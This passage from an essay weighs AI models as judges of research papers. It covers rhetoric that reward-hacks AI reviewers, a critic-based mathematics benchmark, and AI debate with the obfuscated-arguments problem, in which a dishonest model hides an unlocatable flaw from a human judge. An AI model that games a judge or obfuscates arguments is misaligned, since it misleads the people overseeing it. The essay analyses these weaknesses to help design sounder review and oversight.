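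These findings are compatible with the trained judge's steady scores for reworded critiques, because a judge that ignores ordinary variation in style may still respond to a rewrite that someone has picked from dozens for its score. The paraphrased critiques tested whether wording mattered, and nobody had selected them for high scores. A whole paper also gives an author many more ways to influence a reader than a short critique does, such as the order of the results and the confidence of the abstract.

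Better presentation sometimes deserves a higher score. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) cites four studies that found effects of presentation on scores. It treats clarity as worth rewarding and examines whether rhetoric also changes judgements of scientific merit. Making an argument easier to follow doesn't make a false premise true, so an editor could have the judge score clarity on the author's version and everything else on a plain restatement that the author has approved. Someone should compare the two versions, because the author might approve a restatement that repairs the argument.

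Models may also share a preference for the way models write. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches, and all five model judges preferred them, on average, to speeches by human expert debaters. Some of the judges came from other companies, so a preference for their own work can't be the whole explanation. No people rated GPT-4.1's speeches, so they may just have been better. The judges were also asked whether each was a good opening speech, which it could be even if it contained a bad argument.

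### Letting critics try to break an answer

A model's favourable opinion is hard to check, but a specific objection is much easier. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, build a test around this difference. They count an answer as correct if no critic can show that something is wrong with it. Their experiment used eight models, from the old GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and worked as follows:

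1. Each model wrote a question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics.
2. The other models attacked the question and its author's answer. If any attack succeeded, the question was out.
3. The seven other models each answered the questions that were left.
4. The question's author either accepted an answer or named a particular fault in it, and the two models could then argue about it for up to five turns each.
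5. The models not involved voted on whether the fault was real. If they disagreed, a person with a higher degree in mathematics or computer science decided.

The human judges assessed only one alleged mistake at a time and spent about 90 hours on the whole experiment. The resulting ranking agreed well with the models' results on established mathematics competitions. It also hardly changed when weak models, including GPT-3.5, replaced the people as the final judges. GPT-3.5 was by far the worst at answering the questions, but it usually judged others' objections correctly.

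An answer can survive criticism and still be false. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question. In 160 of 3,779 pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one of them was wrong. Nearly all the contradictions came from weak models. Among pairs from the strongest models, at most 0.4 per cent were contradictory. Researchers can rerun the test later with better critics.

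The experiment covered only mathematics, and Marro and colleagues warn against extending the method to subjects such as ethics and policy, where people dispute what counts as an error. But part of the method should carry over to conceptual work. The example of the friend who wants his weapon back shows a specific fault in Cephalus's definition of justice, and one person can check it in a minute. Critics in the experiment could also win by showing that an answer was too obscure to verify, for example because it used a term without defining it. Under that rule, a critic would win against the invented passage about agency.

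A trivial claim would win every time, because nobody can find a counterexample to it. Judges may also disagree about whether a counterexample is valid, as they did about make-believe games. The final vote may then just reproduce the original disagreement, in which case the result should be "unresolved".

### Debate, and arguments with a fault nobody can find

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious arrangement, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. The person may be unable to answer the question alone. But if one system makes a false claim, the other has an incentive to expose it, and the argument can narrow to a single step that the person can check.

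This assumes that the honest side can find the false step. Beth Barnes described in 2020 what happens if it can't, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose one model argues in 100 steps that a training method is safe. The other model examines each step and thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

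0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the second model has good reason to think there is a mistake but can't locate it. It can only report to the judge that something in the argument is probably wrong. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of the same length, so the judge can't tell whether the argument is flawed or the objection is dishonest.

Computer scientists have partly solved this problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, for a broad class of problems, a judge with limited computing time can settle disputes between two systems more powerful than itself, even if it couldn't solve the problem alone. In 2025 the same three proposed a form of debate in which the second model estimates how likely each step is to be true, instead of having to find the bad step. The first model then has to show that one of these estimates is off, which it can't do if its argument contains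 a mistake that it can't locate either.

The guarantee holds only if tiny changes in the estimates wouldn't change the conclusion. The example above fails this condition, because raising the estimate for each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would raise the chance that the whole argument is right from 37 to 90 per cent. An argument that fragile is a poor basis for a decision even if everyone is honest.

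Both results are about questions with a right answer. Cooper and colleagues think that obfuscation is at least as serious a problem in philosophy, and they included a clarity score in LMCA's rubric partly because of it. A reviewer can make the author responsible for clarity and treat any step that no one can check in a reasonable time as missing. Some good arguments will lose under this rule. Newton's method for finding slopes would have lost, since he couldn't explain why it worked.

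### Which jobs to give a model

Readers can freely use a model to look for prior work, because anyone can open the paper it finds and check whether it contains the same idea. They can give the model a plain restatement of each claim and ask for the same idea under other names. If the model finds nothing, that is weak evidence of novelty, as Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarism test showed.

**Proposing objections.** It helps to ask several models for objections, each with the exact sentence that fails and a case that shows it. Someone needs to check every objection by hand, because many will be bad. People accepted only about a third of the counterexamples that Opus 4.5 produced. Giving the models a plausible but wrong objection tests whether they defer to it. Even if the models find no serious fault, it is worth reading on, since three leading models once missed the main flaw in Hsu's paper.

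**Ranking.** A model can sort a large pile of papers so that people read the most promising ones first. It's best to test the model on a few pairs like the Aunt Dahlia critiques before relying on it. It helps to put the submissions in the same plain style, remove hidden text, have the model reason briefly before it scores, and average several runs. People should use the resulting order, not the scores. They should also read a random sample from the bottom of the pile, because otherwise nobody will find out what the model is wrongly rejecting. If authors can consult the same model before they submit, some of them have probably already tailored their papers to it.

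People should make the final decision on a paper, because nobody has shown that a model can tell good full-length conceptual papers from bad ones. The best model in August scored well below the ceiling on a test of judging much shorter texts. A model's criticisms can still affect the outcome. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting no paper with an integrity warning unless a senior reviewer overrides the warning. An editor can apply the same rule to a model's specific objection to the argument, and hold the paper until a named person has answered the objection or agreed with it. A positive assessment from a model shouldn't count towards acceptance at all.
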